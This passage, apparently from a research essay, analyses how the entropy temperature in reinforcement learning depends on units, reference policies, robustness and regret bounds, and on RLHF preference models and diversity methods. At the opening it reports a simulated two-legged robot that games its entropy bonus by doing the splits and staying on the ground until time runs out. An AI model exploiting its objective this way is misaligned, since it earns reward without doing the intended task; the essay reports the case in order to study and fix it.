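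The same study found this behaviour in a simulated two-legged robot, which did the splits and stayed on the ground, collecting the entropy bonus until time ran out. Subtracting the bonus's running average fixed the chain task and improved the robot's results. The subtraction also cancels any constant that the choice of unit adds to the bonus.

Changing the units of the actions can change an agent's preference between tasks with different numbers of action dimensions, even when every run has the same length. Suppose an agent chooses between two one-step tasks, one with a single motor command and the other with two. If an engineer converts the commands from metres to centimetres, the first task gains 4.6 nats of entropy and the second gains 9.2. With no discounting, the odds of choosing the second task become 100 times as high, whatever the temperature.

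### Nonlinear changes

A nonlinear change of description alters the best policy even for a single choice. Suppose a vehicle must cover 100 km at a constant speed between 50 and 100 km/h, and all speeds earn the same reward. The best policy is then the one with the highest entropy, whatever the temperature. If the action is the speed, that policy is uniform over speeds, and the vehicle travels below 75 km/h with probability 1/2. If the action is the duration, between one and two hours, it is uniform over durations, and the probability rises to 2/3.

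In general, if an engineer replaces an action x with y = f(x), the best policy in terms of x becomes proportional to

exp(r(x)/α) × |f′(x)|.

This is equivalent to adding α × log |f′(x)| to the reward. The slope f′ has the same role here as the number of copies did for discrete actions. If the change is linear, the slope is constant, so the added term is the same for every action and drops out.

In soft actor-critic, Haarnoja and colleagues draw a number u from a bell curve and use the nonlinear function tanh to convert it into a command between −1 and 1. They correct the log probability for this conversion, so the entropy is that of the command. If they measured the entropy of u instead, the agent could increase it without limit by widening the bell curve, even though this would eventually push almost every command close to −1 or 1. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion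 Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares tanh with another conversion function. Since the paper defines the ideal policy in terms of commands, the choice of function changes the distribution of u but not the ideal distribution of commands.

### Does a reference policy solve the problem?

A KL penalty depends on the ratio of two probabilities, π(a)/π₀(a). A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Copying an action doesn't change its total probability either, provided the designer divides its reference probability among the copies. In the first example, a reference that gives ½ to the better action and 1/20 to each copy of the worse one restores the better action's probability to 0.881.

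The reference has to stay fixed when the description changes. If a designer resets it to be uniform over the new list of actions, the old problem returns. The table compares the objectives on the branching example with ten later exits and on the choice between rewards of 1 and 0. For that choice, every objective gives 88.1% before the copies are added.

| Objective | Finishes at once | Takes the better action after ten-way copying |
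|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 9% | 42.5% |
| Entropy divided by its range | 33% | 99.0% |
| KL penalty, uniform over listed actions | 50% | 42.5% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference over outcomes | 9% or 50% | 88.1% |

The last row has two entries for the branching example because the designer must decide whether the ten later exits count as ten outcomes or one. For the vehicle, the designer must similarly choose between a reference that is uniform over speeds and one that is uniform over durations. Both are unaffected by a change of coordinates, but they lead to different behaviour. A designer who uses the plain entropy bonus also adopts a reference without stating it, namely the uniform policy over the listed actions or the chosen unit. A KL penalty makes the choice of reference explicit but gives no reason for preferring one to another.

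### What this means for a preference over outcomes

The number of names an outcome has should not affect the choices of an agent that values variety in outcomes. In the first example it does, because after the copying the agent takes the worse action 57.5% of the time. No positive temperature applied to the two outcomes could produce this, since a softmax over two outcomes always favours the one with the higher reward. Choosing evenly between the two outcomes would have given the agent more variety in outcomes and more reward.

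A temperature can describe a preference over outcomes only when paired with a rule for which outcomes count as different, or with a reference policy that serves the same purpose. Without one, "half a point per nat" is incomplete, like a price per box that leaves out the size of the box. For a language model, the rule would have to determine whether differently worded answers with the same meaning count as different outcomes.

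Changing α can make up for a change in the unit of reward, but generally not for a change in how the actions are described. In the first example, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.232 would restore the probability of 0.881. But if the same agent also faced a choice between rewards of 1 and 0 with no copies of either action, the lower α would raise its probability of taking the better action in that choice from 0.881 to 0.987.

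## Can a temperature be derived from a principle?

Automatic tuning makes α the multiplier on an entropy constraint, but the designer still has to choose the target entropy. Other research calculates the temperature from something outside the objective, such as how wrong the reward might be, how little the agent knows, or the resources that information requires. Some of these derivations give definite numbers, but the numbers differ widely for the same choice. The agent does not value entropy itself in any of these derivations.

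### Insurance against a wrong reward

Robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy that does best under the worst disturbance from a permitted set. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the entropy bonus solves a problem of this kind. They imagine an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then alters the rewards, within a limit. For one choice among n actions, we can write the limit as

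average over actions of exp((r(a) − r̃(a))/α) ≤ 1,

where r̃ is the altered reward. The adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others. Its most damaging move is to lower each reward by α log(n × π(a)), which takes most from the actions the agent uses most. The agent is then left with

expected reward + α × H(π) − α log n.

The last term is constant, so the softmax policy has the best worst case. With rewards of 1 and 0 and α = 1, it guarantees 0.620 points, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip and 0.307 for always taking the better action. The adversary's best reply to the softmax policy makes both actions worth 0.620.

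The adversary can never lower a single reward by more than α log n, where n is the number of actions, so a designer who thinks a reward may be too high by at most c can set the temperature α to c/log n. If c is 0.1, the temperature is 0.144 for two actions and 0.043 for ten. Mohammadpour and colleagues also divided by log n when they normalised the entropy bonus.

But the result depends on which errors can occur together. Suppose each reward may be up to 0.1 too high, independently of the other. In the worst case the two actions are worth 0.9 and −0.1, and the agent should always take the better one, so the right temperature is zero. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that this holds generally when the possible errors for each action are independent and do not depend on the policy.

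Derman and colleagues also consider errors that lie within a ball, so the squared errors sum to at most ρ². The penalty is then ρ times the length of the vector of action probabilities, which is not an entropy. In the two-action example, the agent always takes the better action if ρ is 1 or less, and takes it 69% of the time if ρ is 2. Derman and colleagues can recover Shannon entropy from independent errors only by letting the permitted errors depend on the policy. They require the altered reward of an action to exceed the original by at least log(1/π(a)). This condition restates the entropy bonus as a set of rewards, so it gives no independent reason for the bonus. An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), also notes that other measures of entropy correspond to other sets of rewards.

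Eysenbach and Levine extend their result to altered dynamics, such as a new obstacle or a heavier limb. To be guaranteed robustness for a reward r, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward, which combines the logarithm of r with the unpredictability of the next state. Training on r itself with an entropy bonus gives no such guarantee. The size of the permitted alterations is at least the policy's average entropy times the number of steps, so a higher α protects against larger changes. Derman and colleagues call this link between entropy and altered dynamics weak and limited to specific sets.

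The 2021 experiments support the qualitative claim. In a task where a simulated robot inserts a peg into a hole, agents with and without an entropy bonus succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. When an adversary moved it by 1.5 or 2 cm, only the agent with the bonus still succeeded, and beyond that both failed. In another task, the researchers displaced a puck while the robot pushed it. Every agent did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large displacements. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the coefficient still has to be chosen.

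The agent in this derivation maximises its worst-case reward. It randomises its choices to hedge against errors in the reward and the dynamics, and would stop randomising if both were known to be correct.

### Uncertainty that shrinks with data

An agent that does not know the rewards has a reason to try actions that currently look inferior. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, derives a temperature from this uncertainty. His algorithm, K-learning, gives each action an optimistic value based on the agent's beliefs about its mean reward μ:

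K(a) = α log E[exp(μ(a)/α)].

For a bell-curve belief with mean m and standard deviation s, K(a) equals m + s²/(2α), so poorly known actions get a larger bonus. The agent chooses by a softmax over these values at the same temperature α. For any α, α log Σ exp(K(a)/α) is an upper bound on the expected reward of the best action. O'Donoghue picks the α that minimises this bound, which also minimises a bound on regret, the reward lost by not knowing the best action from the start.

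If there are ten actions and the agent has the same bell-curve belief about each, the minimum is at

α = s/√(2 log 10) = 0.466s.

The standard deviation falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data cuts the temperature to about a tenth. When the agent has nothing left to learn, the best temperature is zero and K-learning becomes ordinary Q-learning.

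O'Donoghue also gives a schedule that does not require solving for the minimum. For repeated choices among n actions, the temperature in round t is

α = σ × √(n(1 + log t)/(4t log n)),

where σ sets the scale of the agent's uncertainty. For ten actions that either succeed or fail, with every success rate equally likely beforehand, σ = 0.5 is large enough. The temperature is then 0.52 in the first round, 0.12 in round 100 and 0.017 in round 10,000.

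The bonus matters at least as much as the temperature. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows this with a problem in which only one action's value is unknown. That action is worth either 2 or −2, with equal probability, and the rest are known to be worth 1 or just under 1. A sensible agent tries the unknown action once, because one trial reveals its value. With ten actions, the best temperature for K-learning is about 0.20, and the agent then tries the unknown action in the first round 88% of the time. A plain softmax over expected rewards at α = 0.20 tries it 0.08% of the time, because the action's expected reward is 0. Raising the softmax's temperature does not solve the problem, because even a uniform policy tries the action only 10% of the time.

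In their experiments, the optimal strategy lost 1.5 points on average over the whole run and K-learning lost at most 2.2. The loss under soft Q-learning, which uses the plain entropy objective, grew in proportion to the number of actions even at its best temperature. In a grid where the agent earns a reward only by moving right at every step, K-learning still worked at large sizes where soft Q-learning failed. This held both when the problem was small enough to solve exactly and when the agents used neural networks. With neural networks, K-learning had to approximate the agent's uncertainty, using an ensemble of 20.

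O'Donoghue and colleagues criticised a popular derivation that treats reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. The derivation assumes that an action's probability of being optimal is proportional to exp(value/α), and obtains the entropy bonus from that assumption. They point out that this "probability" generally has little to do with how likely the agent should think the action is to be the best one. The derivation also does not determine α. K-learning stays close to the real probability in one respect, in that it gives every action that might be optimal a positive chance of selection.

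The separate temperatures of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues have a similar source, since they are proportional to σ, a bound on how noisy the rewards are. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ is ½, and an action that the agent has tried 100 times has a temperature of 0.05. The guarantee still holds if the designer underestimates σ, but it worsens exponentially. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) takes up Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' criticism that softmax exploration ignores uncertainty, and directs exploration towards actions expected to yield more information.

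Researchers who want to analyse an agent's records statistically may need to keep its temperature above a minimum, whereas K-learning lowers it towards zero. If a small change in the agent's estimates causes a large change in its behaviour, its policy may never converge. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a softmax policy converges when its temperature is high enough, even if the agent's model of the rewards is wrong.

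### Protection against a worst-case sequence

In a third setting, the agent chooses repeatedly among n actions and sees after each round what every action would have earned. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 but may follow any pattern, including one designed to defeat the agent. Always taking the action with the best record can fail badly. If two actions alternate, with one earning 1 while the other earns 0, a suitable first round makes that action the wrong choice nearly every time.

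The standard remedy is an algorithm called Hedge, or exponential weights. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(η × total reward so far), where η is the learning rate. De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give a short derivation of the best η. They compare the agent's reward in each round with a soft maximum, (1/η) log Σ p(a) exp(η × r(a)). Over T rounds, the soft maxima add up to at least the best action's total minus log n/η. In each round, the agent's expected reward is at most η/8 below the soft maximum. Hence

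regret ≤ log n/η + ηT/8.

A low rate makes the agent slow to favour good actions, and a high one makes it overreact to chance results. The bound is lowest at η = √(8 log n/T), where the two terms are equal. With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.043 and the agent loses at most 107 points in total, or about 0.01 per round.

To convert the learning rate into a temperature, we have to say which reward it applies to. On the total reward, the temperature is 1/η, or 23.3. On the average reward per round, it is 1/(ηT) by the final round, which works out as

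α = 1/√(8T log n) = 0.0023.

An action whose average reward is 0.01 below the best action's is then about 1.4% as likely to be chosen. If the agent plays a million rounds instead, the temperature on average reward falls to 0.00023, while the temperature on total reward rises to 233. Both temperatures describe the same policy, but as the horizon grows, the first goes to zero and the second goes to infinity.

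This derivation gives the most definite temperature, because the result depends only on the number of actions, the number of rounds and the range of the rewards. The temperature is proportional to that range, so if rewards run from 0 to 100, the temperature of 0.0023 becomes 0.23. *Provable local learning rule by expert aggregation for a Hawkes network* (2023) states the version for losses between a and b, in which the learning rate is divided by b − a. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) uses the same theorem to analyse learning in auctions.

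Yet the formula minimises a bound on regret, so a better proof can change the temperature it gives. When the agent does not know T in advance, a textbook version uses √(8 log n/t) in round t. A tighter proof in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) gives √(4 log n/t) instead. In round 10,000, this raises the implied temperature from 0.0023 to 0.0033 and lowers the guaranteed maximum loss from 215 points to 152, although the agent and its rewards are the same. *Towards Minimax Online Learning with Unknown Time Horizon* (2013) treats an unknown T as random, with the probability of T = t proportional to 1/tᵈ, so the designer has to choose d.

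De Rooij and colleagues remove most of these inputs. Their algorithm, AdaHedge, adds up how far the agent's reward has fallen short of the soft maximum, and sets the temperature on total reward to that sum divided by log n. It needs neither the horizon nor the range of the rewards, and multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves its choices unchanged. It starts by following the leader and becomes more cautious only as the shortfall accumulates. *From Many Models, One* (2025), which combines macroeconomic forecasts, describes AdaHedge and the constant learning rate that is optimal in the worst case, but notes that in practice users treat a constant rate as a setting to tune.

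Forecasting also shows that this derivation has little to do with variety. A forecaster can use the Hedge weights to average the predictions of several models, with no random choice. The entropy then describes how widely the forecaster spreads weight across the models.

### The price of information

Economists have a derivation in which α is literally a price. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), a person must choose among actions whose payoffs vary from one situation to the next. The person can study the situation first, at a cost of α for each nat of information. The best strategy takes action a with probability proportional to

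P(a) × exp(payoff(a)/α),

where P(a) is how often the person takes that action across all situations. This is a KL penalty whose reference policy is the person's own average behaviour. If the actions look alike beforehand, P is uniform and the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax, which economists call the multinomial logit model.

The cost applies to the mutual information between situation and action, which measures how much the choice reveals about the situation:

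mutual information = entropy of P − average entropy within each situation.

The penalty falls with randomness of choice within a situation and rises by the same amount per nat with variety across situations. It is zero both for someone who chooses by rolling the same die every day and for someone who does the same thing every day, because neither policy requires any information.

A higher penalty on information can therefore make behaviour less varied. Suppose a commuter can take a bridge or a tunnel. The faster route is worth 1 point and the slower one 0, and the bridge is faster on 80% of days. Checking the traffic subtracts α points per nat of information.

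| Price per nat, α | Takes the faster route | Takes the tunnel | Entropy of routes over all days (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0 |

At α = 1, the commuter never checks and always takes the bridge, and would do the same whenever the bridge is faster on more than 73% of days. By contrast, an agent with an entropy bonus of 1 point per nat takes the slower route 27% of the time, even when it knows for certain which one is slower.

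The same formula also handles duplicate actions, which distort the entropy bonus. If two listed actions are known to have the same payoff, the person treats them as one, so listing an action twice does not make it more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay present this as an answer to an objection that the economist Gérard Debreu raised against the logit model in 1960. Oddly, the dependence on P also means that adding a new action can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, because the new action changes what is worth finding out.

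Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, apply the idea to the effort of deciding. A perfectly rational agent would maximise utility regardless of the effort needed to work out the best action. Their agent incurs a penalty for changes of state during the computation, and the trade-off has the form of free energy in physics, which combines energy and entropy. Without the penalty, the agent maximises expected utility as usual. The penalty is again for moving away from a starting point, so an agent that starts with a narrow set of habits would be penalised for becoming more varied.

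The case for a definite value of α is strongest where somebody pays for information. If a firm spends €500 on interviews for each nat it learns about the candidates, α is €500 per nat, and it should be the same for every post the firm fills by the same method. A better interview technique would lower α even if the firm still wanted the same things from its staff. In many other settings, researchers can only infer α from how random the choices are, and it then explains no more than a fitted temperature would.

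### The temperature that earns the most

The remaining approach treats the temperature as one more setting and chooses it by results. A crude way to do this is to search over fixed values. *Meta-SAC* (Wang and Ni, 2020) automates the choice by adjusting α during training with a metagradient, the gradient of the result of learning with respect to a setting of the learning algorithm. After each policy update, the algorithm calculates how a slightly different α would have changed the new policy's estimated return, and moves α in the direction that raises it. The estimate uses the policy's mean action from typical starting states and leaves out the entropy of that action, but it uses soft values, which include later entropy, because ordinary values worked less well.

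Wang and Ni tested the method on four simulated robots, with five runs each. It matched automatic tuning with an entropy target on three of them and ended about 10% higher on the humanoid, the hardest task. On the easier tasks, a fixed temperature found by a separate search did slightly better. The temperature α soon levelled off under an entropy target, but under the metagradient it changed by much larger factors and fell almost to zero late in training, when the agent had little left to gain from exploring.

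The main advantage of this approach is that it needs no target entropy, although the designer still sets a step size for α. It can't reveal a preference for variety because its criterion contains only reward. If the designer also valued variety in the finished policy, the criterion would need an exchange rate between variety and reward, which is what the method was supposed to find.

### Does the free parameter come back?

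One could reasonably object that these derivations only replace one unknown with another, since the designer must now supply the size of an adversary, a prior, a horizon or a price instead of a temperature. The table applies the derivations to ten actions with rewards between 0 and 1, over 10,000 rounds.

| Derivation | Formula for α | What the designer supplies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | c/log n | Largest error in a reward, c | 0.043 if c = 0.1 |
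| K-learning schedule | σ√(n(1 + log T)/(4T log n)) | Scale of uncertainty, σ | 0.017 if σ = 0.5 |
| Regret bound for Hedge | 1/√(8T log n) | Number of rounds, T | 0.0023 |
| Cost of information | The price of a nat | The price | Depends on the source of information |
| Metagradient | None | A measure of return | Near zero late in training |

The objection is strongest against deriving the temperature from robustness. Few designers know how wrong their reward might be, and an error of 0.1 gives a temperature of 0.043 or zero, depending on whether errors in different rewards are linked. A prior is easier to defend, because data gradually override it. The number of rounds is often known, and AdaHedge does not need it. Replacing an unexplained coefficient with a measurable quantity is progress, even if the designer still has to measure it.

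The largest value in the table is nearly twenty times the smallest, but the derivations don't contradict each other, because they solve different problems. K-learning, for example, receives only the reward of the action it takes, while Hedge receives the rewards of all actions. A temperature therefore follows from a principle only after the designer has decided what the randomness is for.

These temperatures also differ from a preference for entropy. Extending the horizon from 10,000 rounds to a million cuts the Hedge temperature on average reward to a tenth, although the agent's goal stays the same. Robustness and information costs can justify a lasting temperature, because the world may keep changing and information may never become free. But a robot that varies its routes in case one is blocked would stop if it had a perfectly reliable, free traffic report.

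## Do human preference data fix a natural temperature for language models?

In most reinforcement learning, the unit of reward is arbitrary, and the right temperature α changes with it. Rewards learned from human choices are an exception because the standard fitting method measures reward in log odds. The temperature α = 1 then stands out because the softmax policy chooses each answer as often as the fitted model predicts people would.

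### From choices to rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, learns to predict their choices. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

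The odds in favour of y are therefore exp(r(y) − r(y′)). With a reward gap of 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1, so y is preferred 73% of the time. With a gap of 2, it is preferred 88% of the time.

Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose a prompt asks for a drink and 60 of 100 people prefer the answer "tea" to "coffee". If the model predicts a share of p for tea, training maximises 0.6 log p + 0.4 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.6. The gap in reward between the two answers must then be log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Doubling both rewards would raise the predicted share to 69% and fit the data worse, so the data fix the unit of reward. Reward gaps are then log odds, measured in nats like entropy, so α is a pure number.

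### Why the coefficient is 1

The Plackett–Luce model extends the same formula to more than two answers. The share of people who would pick y from the whole list is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers, which is the softmax policy at α = 1. At any other temperature α, the policy is proportional to that share raised to the power 1/α.

Temperatures below 1 therefore exaggerate the majority. At α = 0.1, the odds of 1.5 in favour of tea become 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7, and the policy outputs "tea" 98.3% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, and that an 80% majority becomes 99.9999% at 0.1. Both calculations assume a uniform reference policy.

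Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that entropy with a coefficient of 1 is essentially the only bonus that matches the shares. They add an unknown function R of each answer's probability to its reward, and maximise

Σ π(y) × (r(y) + R(π(y))).

At the optimum, r + R + πR′ must be equal for all answers. If the policy matches the shares, r equals log π plus a constant. The derivative of πR must then be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

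R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constant C₁ and the last term, whose expected value is C₂ times the number of answers, do not affect the best policy, so only the entropy remains. Xiao and colleagues call their objective tuning-free, unlike ordinary maximum-entropy methods, where designers choose the coefficient to improve performance.

### What the reference policy adds

Developers usually train language models with a KL penalty, so the reference policy also influences the result. At α = 1, the odds under the best policy are the preference odds multiplied by the reference odds. Suppose 60% of people prefer "tea" to "coffee". If the reference odds are nine to one for coffee, the trained model outputs "tea" only 14% of the time, but if they are nine to one for tea, it does so 93% of the time.

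Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority's preferences virtually disappear, "preference collapse". A lopsided reference causes it even when the reward model is perfect, and replacing the KL divergence with related measures does not help. Stopping training early reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the objective has the wrong optimum. They sampled pairs of answers from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference very often gave one answer nearly all the probability of the pair, while the reward model divided it much more evenly. They suspect that differences in length explain this. If every token has a probability of one half, an answer with ten extra tokens is about a thousand times less likely.

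### Matching shares in real text

Removing the reference can instead make the model produce nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the plain entropy bonus, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. In one example, a Llama-2-7B model trained this way repeated the word "thank" over and over. The cause may be the huge number of meaningless strings, as in the entropy explosions described earlier. A string whose reward is ten points below a sensible answer's is only 1/22,000 as likely, but OPT's vocabulary offers 50,272 ways to fill a single position. The shares also apply to individual texts, so an opinion gains probability if people can word it in more ways, as with the duplicated actions above.

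Their remedy applies the entropy bonus only where the reference probability exceeds a threshold, and the KL penalty elsewhere. Among the answers above the threshold, the best policy still matches the shares. The experiments used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A whole 250-token answer almost never has a probability that high, so the thresholds presumably apply to individual tokens, whereas the theorem is about whole answers.

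The measure of success was the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for two sampled answers to each prompt and the reward model's shares. On Llama-2-7B, the average fell by 29%, from 2.23 under the KL penalty to 1.57 under the new method. On OPT-1.3B, it fell by 41%, from 1.16 to 0.68. The second result comes from a run that divided the reward by 0.1, which is equivalent to α = 0.1 on the original reward and also sharpened the shares the model had to match. With the original reward, the divergence on OPT-1.3B fell from 1.17 to 0.89.

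The experimental result is much weaker than the mathematical one. The models still did not match the shares closely. A model that put all its probability on an answer that the reward model gave a 21% share would score 1.57. On Llama-2-7B, the new method also more than doubled the length of the answers and lowered the reported entropy from 1.05 to 0.79, although it was meant to preserve diversity.

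### Separating entropy from the reference

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference but give it a weight of its own, β. Their objective is

expected reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π₀),

where the cross-entropy H(π, π₀) = −Σ π(y) log π₀(y) measures how improbable the policy's answers are under the reference. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, so setting β = α gives the usual KL penalty. The best policy is proportional to π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α). The table shows how often it says "tea" when 60% of people prefer tea.

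| Objective | Reference says "tea" 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, α = 0.1 | 86.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| KL penalty, α = 1 | 14.3% | 60% | 93.1% |
| Separate weights, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 54.6% | 60% | 65.1% |
| Entropy bonus only, α = 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Raising the KL penalty coefficient to 1 stops the language model from exaggerating majority preferences, but it also gives the reference model much more influence. If entropy and the reference model have separate weights, a designer can raise the entropy weight α and still use the reference model to discourage nonsense.

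Soft Preference Learning (SPL) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same optimum as RLHF. At SPL's optimum, raising α while β stays fixed flattens the DPO policy over whole answers but preserves their ranking. Changing the token-by-token sampling temperature T can alter that ranking.

In the diversity experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human comparisons of chatbot answers and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, and SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised T in all nine combinations. In six of them, it also beat DPO with rules that discard unlikely tokens. DPO produced mostly nonsense when T was above about 1.5, while SPL stayed mostly readable even at α = 1.1, though its quality declined.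 On 60 political statements, SPL at α = 0.2 expressed a wider range of opinions than DPO. This test measured only the spread of opinions, not whether they matched any population's.

The next table gives the proportion of mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. GSM8K contains grade-school problems and MATH contains harder ones.

| Problems | DPO | DPO, T = 1.1 | SPL, α = 0.11 | SPL, α = 0.12 |
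|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |

SPL did best on the hard problems, though at a different temperature for each dataset, and DPO did best on the medium ones. With a single attempt, DPO scored 34% on easy GSM8K problems, compared with 24% for SPL at α = 0.11. When both methods discarded unlikely tokens, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on the hard MATH problems.

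Entropy helps on hard problems because one success in many attempts is enough. Raising the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 0.5% increases the chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts from 12% to 47%. On an easier problem, lowering the success rate per attempt from 10% to 5% makes almost no difference to that chance. Entropy is useful here because it makes a correct answer more likely, which is no reason to value it for its own sake.

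SPL also improved calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO left the model worse calibrated than it was before preference training. As α increased, calibration recovered and eventually became better than the original model's, with similar accuracy.

The mathematics results do not support a coefficient of 1. At α = 0.12, a 60/40 split still becomes 97/3. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best with α somewhere between 0.1, the usual KL penalty here, and 1, which gives proportional representation. One reason they suggest is noise in the data. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one dataset, and researchers think much of this disagreement was random.

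### If the choice model is wrong

The coefficient of 1 comes from the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula. The probit model, another standard account of choice, assumes that errors of judgement follow a bell curve. Under that model, a 60/40 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.253 standard deviations, and a softmax policy needs α = 0.62 to reproduce the split. A 99/1 split requires α = 0.51, so no single temperature matches both. Xiao and colleagues derive replacement bonuses for a family of other choice models but leave open which model describes people best.

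A survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, lists cyclic preferences and differences among raters as two common violations of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one third of people rank tea above coffee above juice, another third rank coffee above juice above tea, and the rest rank juice above tea above coffee. Each drink then beats one rival two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The fitted rewards are all equal, so the model wrongly predicts an even split for every pair.

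Even when the model fits every comparison perfectly, the fitted shares may not match the shares of people who like each answer best. Suppose half of a population ranks tea first, juice second and coffee last, and the other half ranks coffee first, juice second and tea last. Every pair splits 50/50, so the fitted rewards are equal and a coefficient of 1 gives juice a third of the probability, though it is nobody's first choice. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that populations with different first choices can produce identical pairwise data, so no method that uses only the pairwise shares can always recover the first choices.

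They work with upper limits instead. An answer's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest share in any pairwise comparison, and their basic method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit. In the example all three limits are ½, so each drink still gets a third. However, the method guarantees every answer at least a known fraction of its true share. In this example the fraction is two thirds.

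### What the shares record

A 60/40 split may mean that 60% of people firmly prefer tea, that everyone is torn and would choose tea six times in ten, or that some raters were careless. The reward model assigns the same reward gap of 0.405 in each case.

Careless labelling calls for a temperature below 1. If 80% of people prefer tea but one label in five is random, the recorded share is 74%, and a policy needs α = 0.75 to restore the 80%. With the same labelling noise and a true share of 60%, it needs α = 0.80. A reward model that overfits its data exaggerates the gaps between rewards, which calls for a temperature above 1. If it doubles every gap, the policy needs α = 2. Xiao and colleagues accept that α can usefully correct an imperfect reward model. That is sensible, but it means somebody has to tune α again.

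In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study people who differ in how much they care about the outcome. Each person follows a separate Bradley–Terry formula, and the single fitted reward describes a "mythical user". Suppose 60% of people gain 0.1 from tea and nothing from coffee, while 40% gain 1 from coffee and nothing from tea. If people choose decisively, with odds of exp(50 × the difference in gain), tea wins 59.6% of comparisons. But always answering "coffee" gives an average gain of 0.40, compared with 0.06 for always answering "tea". Answering "tea" 59.6% of the time and "coffee" the rest gives about 0.20. This limits the harm from following the majority, though it takes no account of how much people care. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes only one comparison and choices are this decisive, every method has a worst case in which the best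 possible average gain is at least 25 times what the method achieves.

The answers that people prefer may also differ from those they would write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, consider a reference policy that already reproduces the answers people write. Under a KL penalty with any finite α, a reward that distinguishes between those answers moves the model away from the human distribution. They tested a related prediction by training two models on human-written answers weighted by popularity. Favouring the popular answers made unseen human answers less likely under the model than equal weighting did, but so did favouring the unpopular ones. A coefficient of 1 can therefore reproduce, at best, people's choices between answers, not the distribution of answers they write.

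### Should a model match the shares?

Matching is only one standard of fairness. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Xiao co-wrote, calls it natural to require that a model output any answer that beats every other by majority vote. Voting theorists call such an answer a Condorcet winner. If people split 60/40 in favor of tea, a model that follows this rule answers tea 100% of the time.

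Shi and colleagues study training methods that treat alignment as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answer that more people prefer. These methods can guarantee choosing a Condorcet winner when one exists, and can spread probability over several answers when none does. But they prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches the target shares, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

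Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy both ideals, and offer a compromise. If u(y) is the upper limit on an answer's share, their policy is proportional to u(y) × exp(u(y)/α), with α in place of their own parameter. This policy is optimal under a KL penalty when u is the reward and the proportional policy is the reference. It approaches the proportional policy when α is very high and the majority rule when α is near zero. α is therefore a temperature that sets the balance between the two ideals, and preference data do not determine it.

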